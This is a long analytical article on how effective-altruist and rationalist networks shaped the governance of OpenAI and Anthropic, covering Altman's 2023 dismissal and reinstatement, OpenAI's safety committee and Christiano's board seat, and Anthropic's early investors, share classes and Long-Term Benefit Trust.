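Open Philanthropy planned to review the partnership informally each year and more thoroughly at the end of the grant's three years. The first question on its list was whether the grant had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published an answer. It would have been judging its own decision, but a review written in 2020 would at least show what it believed before ChatGPT led people to reconsider.

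An increase in OpenAI's safety research during those years would be limited evidence of Karnofsky's influence, because Christiano was already at the lab and wanted more alignment research too. Testimony from the other directors would be more helpful, especially from one who disagreed with Karnofsky at the time and says he changed their mind.

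## Did these ties lead to Sam Altman's removal, and what is left of them at OpenAI?

Ties to effective altruism help explain how at least one of the four directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 joined OpenAI's board, but they explain much less about the vote itself. The directors' sworn testimony and a law firm's review both indicate that they had stopped trusting what Altman told them. Within five days he was chief executive again, and the two directors with documented ties, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were leaving the board. The most important tie today is Paul Christiano, once Karnofsky's housemate, who in September 2026 joined the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI.

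### Six directors, four votes

OpenAI's board had shrunk from nine directors to six by November 2023, after Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. TelecomTV's *OpenAI announces leadership transition*, a reprint of OpenAI's statement, lists the other three as independent directors.

| Director | Main job | Documented tie to effective altruism | Part in the dismissal |
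|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | AI policy researcher at Georgetown University | Former employee of Open Philanthropy | Voted for it |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Served as a trustee of Effective Ventures UK, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism | Voted for it |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Not established | Voted for it |
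| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | Not established | Voted for it |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president | Not established | Lost his seat |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Not established | Lost his job and his seat |

Directors whose ties to the rationalists are not established may still have had some. OpenAI's statement, for example, gives D'Angelo's job but not whom he knew or where he gave money. Sutskever knew the rationalists' arguments well enough to summarise Scott Alexander's essay for Musk in 2016, but he did so to answer its criticism. Altman, whom the board dismissed, also had a tie to the rationalists if influence counts as one, since he has said that Yudkowsky influenced the decision to start OpenAI.

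Four of the board's six members voted to remove Altman, a bare majority. If Sutskever had sided with Altman and Brockman, the board would have split three to three, and a tie would normally leave a chief executive in his job. The three independent directors could not have dismissed Altman without Sutskever, even if all three had been committed effective altruists.

In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The board's makeup changed when several directors left in quick succession, for different reasons. On the old board of nine, the four votes that removed Altman would have been one short of a majority. The departures therefore mattered at least as much to the result as any director's beliefs about AI.

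### Five days in November

The dismissal began when Sutskever told the independent directors about his concerns. They asked for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo. He opened it by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email, and only to the independent directors, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions he would find a way to end them.

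On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving and that Murati would temporarily run the company. The directors said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to keep his job, but he resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) cites a report that three more people left that day, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had not known about the removal in advance.

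Over the weekend the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever said in his deposition that Toner told the other directors about the proposal, but he did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as a lot more supportive, with Toner probably the most supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

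Murati had meanwhile joined the people trying to bring Altman back. VentureBeat reported that many investors also wanted him back, and that Altman wanted the directors to resign and clear him of wrongdoing. On Sunday he posted a photograph of himself wearing a guest badge at OpenAI's office. That night the directors told staff in a memo that they stood by their decision, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out*. They replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

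Shear had publicly supported slowing down work on advanced AI. Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) reprints his first message as interim CEO. He wrote that the board had handled the dismissal "very badly", and he promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days. He also planned to speak to staff, investors and customers, and to push for changes in governance if the findings justified them.

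Shear didn't get the 30 days. Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. Zahn (2023) reported in *What to know about new OpenAI interim CEO Emmett Shear* that about 600 OpenAI employees threatened on Monday to resign unless Altman came back. Sutskever also signed their letter. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to reinstate Altman, and Shear stepped down after what he called 72 "very intense" hours. He wrote that he was "deeply pleased by this result", according to Fortune (2023).

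Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board in the settlement. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter's account of the week, notes that D'Angelo was the only director to stay. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat.

### Was it ideology?

The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's removal, reviewing more than 30,000 documents and conducting dozens of interviews, including with the former directors. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed the decision to a loss of trust between the directors and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. If effective altruist ideas had driven the vote, the directors should have objected to what Altman was building or how fast he was building it. WilmerHale also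 found that the directors' public statement about his candour had accurately described their reasons.

An obvious weakness of the review is that Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI also published only a summary. And a company that sells AI has a commercial reason to prefer the explanation that its directors fell out with their chief executive over the explanation that they thought its products were dangerous. But the review was not a whitewash, since it found that the old board had acted within its powers. Taylor also told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith, according to the Daily Journal. The review also found, however, that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

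Shear gave the same explanation months earlier. Before taking the job he had asked the directors for their reasons, and he wrote that they had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" and that their reasoning was "completely different from that". He added that he wouldn't have taken the job without their support for commercialising OpenAI's models, which directors who wanted to stop the company's progress would have been unlikely to promise. Some readers in the rationalist community took the word "specific" as a hint that safety had played a more general part, which is possible but fits poorly with the rest of his statement.

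The directors' 2026 testimony agrees with both accounts. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner described at the trial a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to the board's oversight. McCauley told the court that the board "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, she also said that OpenAI's senior leaders had brought concerns to the directors.

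Altman denies the charge, and told the court that he believes he is an honest and trustworthy businessperson. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whether Altman had misled his directors.

The witnesses against Altman were not fully independent of each other, because Sutskever got much of his evidence from Murati and did not check it with the other people involved. For example, he wrote that Altman had misrepresented a colleague's opinion about whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed a review by the company's deployment safety board. In his deposition, he admitted that he had never asked the colleague, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". If Murati was mistaken about an episode, Sutskever probably repeated the mistake in his memo, which the independent directors read as the work of a company founder.

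Murati herself testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She had wanted him back in 2023, so she had no obvious reason to exaggerate what he had done before then.

The directors also had their own complaints. Toner had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Zilis, who was on the board at the time, testified that the whole board had expressed "extreme concern" about hearing nothing in advance, according to a live blog of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Zilis was hardly neutral, since Musk's lawyers called her as a witness. But directors with very different connections shared the objection she described, which was about a lack of information rather than doctrine.

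### The evidence for ideology

The other explanation still has some merit. McCauley testified that she doubted the board could oversee the company's commercial arm just as the stakes for AI safety were "going to get a lot higher". Sutskever told the court that Altman's behaviour was not conducive to "any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, according to the website of the radio station 97.9 WEVE. Directors who thought AGI might be catastrophic had more reason than most to dismiss a chief executive they could not believe, because he was the only person who could tell them whether a dangerous system was ready for release.

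On this reading, fear of AI made the complaint more serious but was not its source. This fits most of the testimony. It also makes the directors' ties less important, because people who aren't effective altruists can have the same fear. Sutskever had it, and Altman said in 2015 that he did too.

Concerns about candour alone don't easily explain a remark attributed to Toner. Sutskever testified that when executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, she replied that this would be consistent with the company's mission. OpenAI was a charity whose purpose was to make AGI benefit humanity, and a charity's directors owe their loyalty to its purpose. David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that such a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission. Toner was applying that rule to an extreme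 case, though her reply would have sounded like fanaticism to many employees. Sutskever accepted that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission in extreme circumstances, but thought it definitely wasn't in November 2023.

The merger talks are the best evidence that personal ties mattered. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy when it was run by Karnofsky, whose wife was Anthropic's president. But the talks came after the vote, when OpenAI was losing senior staff and needed somebody to run it, and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and knew the research. If the directors had dismissed Altman to hand OpenAI to Anthropic, they would presumably have dealt with the practical obstacles first. The account of the talks also comes from a man who opposed the merger and was recalling it two years later.

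A dispute over her board seat may have given Toner a more personal reason to want Altman gone. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembers it, praised Anthropic. He thought the article was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. But the dispute cannot explain why Sutskever, who had supported her leaving, started the process that removed Altman.

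The ties probably did matter in a more ordinary way. Toner's vote was as necessary as Sutskever's, and she most likely owed her seat in part to Karnofsky's good opinion. If a director from Altman's circle had held that seat, the vote might well have failed. Open Philanthropy's network had helped put an independent-minded person on the board, as a funder worried about safety would want, but there is no evidence that anyone at Open Philanthropy knew about the dismissal beforehand.

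### Why the directors lost

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make employees stay. Only four directors remained after Friday's vote. When Sutskever changed sides, the three independent directors could still have outvoted him and kept Altman out, but the company would have lost most of its researchers.

The threat to leave was easy to believe once Microsoft had hired Altman, because its new department offered employees a place to continue the same work with many of the same colleagues. Even an employee with no opinion of Altman had a good reason to sign the letter. If most of the staff left, the research would stop and any shares in the company would lose much of their value, so staying made sense only if others stayed. Each signature made a mass departure more likely, which gave the next person another reason to sign.

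Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it supplied the company's computing and much of its money. Zilis testified that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them". She took this to mean that Microsoft had complete control of OpenAI, and found it terrifying. DeepMind depended on Alphabet in much the same way.

The directors made their position worse by acting secretly and hastily. They did not warn Microsoft or the staff, or give Altman a chance to answer the accusations. Afterwards they offered little explanation beyond a sentence about candour, so employees had little else to weigh against what they knew of Altman. McCauley testified that she heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning staff to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, thought the directors had not followed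 "a process that could be trusted".

If Sutskever was right that Altman would have ended the discussions, the directors needed secrecy to hold a vote at all. But secrecy also kept them from finding out how people would react. WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever, who worked there every day, had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. He later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

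Altman said on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him, but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a kind of governance failure. When a lawyer asked him about the remark in court, he pointed out that the outgoing directors had rehired him and appointed their successors, California Insider reported.

The outgoing directors got some concessions in return. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain theirs, and the new board promised an independent review. OpenAI announced at the same time that it would give Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board. Altman became a director again in March 2024, when the review ended. Three new directors joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The three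 had experience governing large organisations, which the old board lacked, but none had made a career in AI safety.

### The safety staff leave

In May 2024, six months after Altman's removal, Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. They had led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. According to Fortune (2024), Leike said the company had neglected "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". He had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time before reaching a breaking point.

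Sutskever gave a different reason for leaving. He said in his deposition that he had a "big new vision" that suited a new company better, and he founded Safe Superintelligence that year. His departure is therefore weaker evidence than Leike's that OpenAI had turned away from safety, although he had tried and failed to remove Altman and may have had reasons for leaving besides the one he gave.

In 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team and its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI Readiness, testified that members could look for other jobs inside OpenAI, but she left because she saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about. She had also noticed the company shifting from research toward products, and worried that the new directors had less safety experience than the ones they replaced. Under cross-examination,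 she accepted that building AI takes huge amounts of computing power, which OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft.

These departures are weak evidence about effective altruism, because a person can work on AI safety for years without any connection to it. But they show that the failed dismissal did not protect people who shared the directors' concerns. After November 2023, a researcher who thought OpenAI was becoming careless could still complain to the board, but the directors most likely to listen had gone.

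### Who oversees OpenAI now

The board first responded to the resignations by creating a Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2024) announced on 28 May. The committee had 90 days to produce recommendations for the full board. Its first members were Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, who was thus helping to supervise his own decisions. Morris (2024) reports in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* that Altman left the committee that September, when it also gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay model launches.

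In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its ownership. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and owns a large stake in it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had spent a year reviewing the plan, and OpenAI made commitments to them in return. Fortune (2025) reported that the main commitment is that decisions about safety and security must come before financial considerations.

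Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. California's agreement gives him the right to attend all the company's board meetings and to see the information it receives about AI safety. He said the agreements largely confirm powers the committee already had. But they make those powers harder to remove quietly, since removing them would now break the company's promise to a state.

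The committee's weak point is likely to be the Foundation's financial interests. A lawyer for Microsoft told the court in 2026 that the Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $200 billion. If the committee delayed an important model and the company's value fell by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion that it could have spent on its charitable work. The directors have promised to ignore such losses when they make safety decisions. They are also not fully separate from the people they oversee, because Taylor chairs both boards.

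### Christiano's return

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI gave Christiano a seat on the Foundation's board and on the committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he also joined the company's board, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer there. The Foundation made the appointment, so its description is safer to rely on. He can vote on the Foundation's decisions and on what the committee recommends or delays, but at the company's board meetings he can only listen and argue.

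Few people have more of these ties than Christiano, who had been Karnofsky's housemate, an adviser to Open Philanthropy and OpenAI's head of alignment research. But the Foundation had good reasons to want him anyway. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He has also worked on testing advanced models for the US government under two administrations. There is no sign that anyone paid for his seat, whereas a funder secured Karnofsky's with a grant.

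In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% over the next three. The figures imply that he expects the danger to grow, since a steady 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years. He calls them subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He mainly fears that AI will soon automate AI research, and that each generation of systems will quickly build a better one before anyone knows how to control them.

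Christiano does not think OpenAI or the wider industry is on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that he joined because OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", and that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. Open Philanthropy made a similar bet in 2017. Christiano has more power than Karnofsky did, because the committee can explicitly delay a launch. But the committee had four members in late 2025, so if nobody has left, he is one of five and needs two others to agree with him.

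His government job, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, creates a different kind of conflict. He is recused from all model evaluations there, so he cannot judge OpenAI's competitors. This protects the government's future decisions, but he still knows what he has learned about other companies' systems. The recusal also covers only his government work, and his role at OpenAI is to take part in decisions about safety.

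Christiano wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can see if the company delays a model, but unless the committee publishes its reasons, they will not know whether he asked for the delay or how many launches went ahead after he objected.

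## How do these networks reach into Anthropic's ownership and governance?

Investors close to the rationalists and effective altruists provided much of Anthropic's first capital, and all five of its original trustees had ties to Open Philanthropy or GiveWell. Neither movement has much formal power at the company now. Anthropic has raised over a thousand times what it raised in its first round, and only one of the original trustees remains. When the company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, its seven founders kept control of most shareholder votes.

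The strongest remaining ties are therefore the founders' own. Daniela Amodei, the president, is married to Karnofsky, who works at the company. All seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which could make them leading donors to the movements whose members first invested in Anthropic.

### Why the founders left OpenAI

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah started Anthropic in 2021. All seven had worked at OpenAI, where Dario was vice president for research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* says they left OpenAI in 2020, while TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* says 2021, possibly because they did not all leave at once.

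Anthropic's founders worried that OpenAI under Altman was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Dario has said that he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders. The two explanations are compatible because he had written most of OpenAI's charter, which commits the lab to developing powerful AI safely. He probably agreed with most of what the charter promised but doubted that the leaders would keep to it. But both explanations favour the founders, who now compete with OpenAI and market Anthropic as the more careful company.

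Several of the founders knew effective altruism well, though someone could have left OpenAI for these reasons without knowing about it. Dario and Clark both signed the Giving What We Can pledge, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Kaplan's story about discussing charities in a car is a weaker link, and Olah's fellowship from Thiel's foundation is not a link to effective altruism. There is no established tie for Brown or McCandlish. Ben Mann published a post in 2019 called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Transformer names him as a co-founder, but Anthropic's prospectus does not list him among the seven.

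Of these ties, Daniela Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky is the closest to the company's decisions. She is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. Karnofsky led the work on a new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of its models, which the company announced in February 2026. At the end of September, Amodei held about 241 million shares, including some options and stock awards, worth about $20 billion at the listing price of $83. Karnofsky thus helped write rules that could hold back a product, and holding one back might shrink his household's fortune. The pledge reduces that conflict, but the 20% it doesn't cover would still be worth about $4 billion.

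Dario Amodei has said he is not part of the effective altruism movement. Transformer reports that he and his sister Daniela have both distanced themselves from it, but still describes a "very public entanglement". Transformer has no obvious reason to exaggerate the connection, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

### The first investors

Jaan Tallinn, who once owned about 1% of DeepMind, led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) puts the company's value in that round at $623 million. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* cites an estimate of about $461 million from PitchBook, which collects data on private investments. If both values include the new money, the investors bought between about 20% and 27% of Anthropic.

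Tallinn has not disclosed how much of the $124 million he invested. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic. Teraz może zostać jednym z największych wygranych* credits him with all of it, but a lead investor does not usually supply a whole round, and Moskovitz also took part in the early funding. Tallinn told Äripäev's start-up site that several later rounds had considerably diluted the stake held by his investment firm, Metaplanet.

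At the listing price, 1% of Anthropic was worth about $15 billion, counting shares the company may still have to issue. Tallinn's 1% of DeepMind had been worth $6 million. He could make tens of billions of dollars, as the press has reported, only if he kept more than 1% of Anthropic, which is possible but unconfirmed. Äripäev valued his fortune at €474 million in 2024 and Rzeczpospolita now puts it above $10 billion, so most of his wealth may depend on the company.

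There is better evidence for why Tallinn invested in Anthropic than for why he invested in DeepMind. People familiar with the investment told CNBC that Tallinn wanted to support a company that put safety first and did not expect to make a profit. CNBC also reported that he and Dario Amodei became close through effective altruism, and a person familiar with the matter said that Yudkowsky had influenced Tallinn's views on AI. Together, these claims link rationalist ideas fairly directly to Anthropic's funding. But NDTV Profit, Rzeczpospolita and Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* all repeat the same CNBC report, so they count as one source. Rzeczpospolita adds that Tallinn declined to comment.

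News reports disagree about who owned Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic. NDTV Profit says he invested through Open Philanthropy, whereas the Associated Press says the stake belonged to him and Cari Tuna. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the couple had moved it to a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but did not name the non-profit. That explanation makes more sense if the couple owned the shares themselves, since a grantmaker's shares could not have enriched them. The transfer removed their personal financial interest in Anthropic's success, but the non-profit will still have more to give away if the shares rise in value.

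FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, was another early investor and came to own roughly 8% of Anthropic. FTX collapsed in 2022, and its bankruptcy estate sold the stake to institutional buyers in 2024 for $884 million, according to Augment's newsletter *Anthropic's S-1*. Court records would be a better source for the price, and the reported sum may not cover every sale. An 8% stake was worth about $120 billion at Anthropic's 2026 listing price, although later funding rounds would have diluted FTX's holding. The sale ended Anthropic's financial tie to Bankman-Fried, a notorious donor to effective altruism.

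### The much larger sums that followed

Technology companies and investment funds with no evident connection to either movement have supplied nearly all of Anthropic's money since then.

| When | Main investors | Amount | Tie to rationalists or effective altruists |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, 2021 | Tallinn, with Moskovitz also an early investor | $124 million | Both men funded work on AI risk |
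| Early investment, sold in 2024 | FTX | Unconfirmed | Bankman-Fried was a leading EA donor |
| Year to May 2024 | Mostly Amazon and Google | $7 billion | None evident |
| November 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia | Up to $15 billion | None evident |
| Series H, 2026 | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia | $65 billion | None evident |
| Stock market listing, November 2026 | Public investors and a private placement | About $107 billion | None evident |

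The figures for Microsoft and Nvidia come from Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025), and those for Series H come from MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*. The $107 billion includes at least $1.9 billion that the founders received for more than 23 million of their own shares, at $83 each.

The early investors' share of the money Anthropic has raised is a poor guide to their share of the company, or to how much Anthropic needed them when it had no product to sell. The first round, in 2021, made up less than 0.1% of the $141.1 billion raised by the end of June 2026, but it bought far more of the company per dollar than later rounds did. Series H was over 500 times as large and bought less than 7% of the company, which was by then valued at $965 billion.

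Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the listing price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). They also supply much of its computing, as Alphabet does for DeepMind and Microsoft has done for OpenAI. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google's cloud business and $110 billion with Amazon's "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi. Amazon and Google receive shares without ordinary votes, but these contracts give Anthropic a strong reason to keep its revenue growing.

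### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business now is, and its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023, is supposed to let people without shares in the company choose a majority of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five "financially disinterested" members whose power to choose directors would grow over time to reach that majority.

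Before the listing, Anthropic divided its stock into five classes that separate votes from money. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes them from the prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Founders, public investors and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
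| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | No ordinary votes | Yes |

The trust and Founder LLC each hold a single special share. Inside Founder LLC, each founder still at the company has one vote, and the majority decides how to use the 50.1%. The Amodeis therefore need two of the other five founders to agree with them. The founders also use their share to decide elections for the three directors the trust does not choose, so public investors cannot elect any director against the founders' wishes.

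The trust took years to gain a majority on Anthropic's board, and that majority was fragile. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that, with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, directors chosen by the trust made up most of the board. Five weeks later Jay Kreps, another director chosen by the trust, resigned. The trust has the right to fill four of the seven seats, but his resignation left one of those four empty. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, counted three trust-appointed directors among the remaining six, which is not a majority.

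It is also hard to tell which directors the trust chose. When Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, joined the board in February 2026, Anthropic said that stockholders and the trust elect the directors, but didn't say which had elected him. Kingston first assumed Liddell was one of the trust's choices, then decided Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei instead. If Kingston was right, the trust's majority that April depended on a founder who was the chief executive's sister. The blogger thezvi, who read the full prospectus, likewise calls one of the trust's four seats "trickier" than the rest.

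Under the exchange's rules, the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", so its nominating committee does not have to be independent. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust was meant to keep the board independent of people with a financial interest, but its power over the board has allowed one of the largest shareholders to help choose board candidates. The audit and pay committees are still fully independent.

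### Who has served on the trust

Anthropic chose the first trustees, and sitting trustees choose their successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) compares this with the way a hospital's directors replace one another. The trustees consult the company before they choose, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Choosing their own successors protects the trustees from shareholders, who cannot vote them out, but it also means Anthropic's original choices can influence the trust long after the first trustees have left.

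| Trustee | Time on the trust | Main background | Tie to rationalists or effective altruists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Original member, now chair | Global health | Former managing director of GiveWell |
| Kanika Bahl | Original member, left January 2026 | Runs the charity Evidence Action | Open Philanthropy gave her charity over $100 million |
| Zachary Robinson | Original member, left January 2026 | Non-profit management | Former chief of staff at Open Philanthropy |
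| Paul Christiano | Original member, since left | AI safety research | Former adviser to Open Philanthropy and housemate of Karnofsky |
| Jason Matheny | Original member, since left | Technology and security policy | Founded an organisation that received over $40 million from Open Philanthropy |
| Richard Fontaine | Current member | Runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Not established |
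| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to summer 2026 | Law and international affairs | Not established |
| Ben Bernanke | Since July 2026 | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book |
| Christopher Stubbs | Since October 2026 | Physicist and former dean of science at Harvard | Not established |

The original trustees' links to Open Philanthropy and GiveWell differ in strength. Robinson had worked for Open Philanthropy. Bahl ran a charity that received Open Philanthropy money for work on global poverty, and such a grant doesn't suggest that the funder told her what to think about AI. But Anthropic could have looked anywhere for five people without a financial stake in it, and it chose five from the professional circle of its president's husband. The most innocent explanation is that the founders picked people they already knew and trusted.

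Shah is now the only trustee who has worked for an effective altruist organisation. According to Kingston, Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which suggests that he takes MIRI's argument seriously. This is at most an intellectual tie, since he made his career in academic economics and at the Federal Reserve.

Cuéllar's short term exposed a different weakness in the trust's independence. Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment on 21 January, when he was running the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. By August he had left the trust for a job at Anthropic, according to Social Science Space's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The ban on financial interests covers trustees only while they serve, so one who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. There is no evidence that this affected anything Cuéllar did. Requiring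 former trustees to wait a year or two before joining the company would deal with the problem, and if Anthropic has such a rule, it did not apply to him.

Stubbs joined the trust on 21 October, a month before the listing, bringing its known membership to four, as CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported. The trust is meant to have five members.

### Who can change the trust's powers

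Before the listing, critics complained that investors could override the trust under conditions that Anthropic had not published. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can now override the trust if they act together. Employees vote through their Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, so those who have pledged more have more votes. Their culture of giving came partly from effective altruism.

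The founders' share will eventually expire, and the employees' shares with it. Thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. Companies once used this arrangement to stop hostile takeovers, because a buyer could replace only about a third of the directors each year. It would suit a company that worries about its AI falling into the wrong hands, but it would also protect directors who were doing a bad job.

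Anthropic has also made provisions in case the trust's share disappears or passes to someone with no commitment to the mission. Directors would then still have to follow the company's rules on its public benefit purpose. The company said these provisions would "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Flexibility is useful in an untried structure, but the same provisions could help a future management get rid of an inconvenient trust.

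### What would happen if the trust and investors disagreed?

Suppose that in 2027 Anthropic finishes a model that would bring in billions of dollars a month. The trustees fear that people could lose control of it and want six more months of testing. The largest shareholders want it on sale immediately because a competitor is about to release something similar.

The trustees cannot block the launch or dismiss Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can act only by electing and removing directors. They would first try to persuade the four directors they had elected. If all four voted for a delay, it would pass by four votes to three. If one of them thought the model was safe, the delay would fail by the same margin, and the trustees would have to replace that director and hope the board voted again before the launch. If Daniela Amodei held one of the four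 seats and wanted to launch, the trustees would start with at most three votes.

Shareholders would have fewer options still. They could not replace the directors, since the founders' 50.1% would outvote all the Class A shares combined. They could sue, but the directors of a public benefit corporation may put its purpose ahead of some profit, and Anthropic has warned investors that it might delay or give up opportunities for that reason. They could also sell their shares. A falling price would not force the board to act, but it would hurt employees, who own a lot of stock.

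The founders would therefore probably decide the dispute. If they supported the delay, the shareholders could not overturn it by vote. If they wanted to launch, they could overrule the trust with the employees' support, but without it the trust's directors would keep their majority. The investors' best hope would be to persuade the founders and employees.

Employees' own wealth would also depend on how they voted. Even an employee who planned to give everything away could reason that a delay would leave less money for malaria nets. At OpenAI in 2023, staff defeated the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff would not need to make such a threat, because they already have a formal role in overruling the people who oversee the company.

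Anthropic could afford a six-month delay. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing brought in more than $100 billion, and $69.8 billion of its spending commitments fall due within a year. A delay of several years would be much harder to afford. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and it can pay for them only by selling AI or finding more investors.

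### The critics and the company's answers

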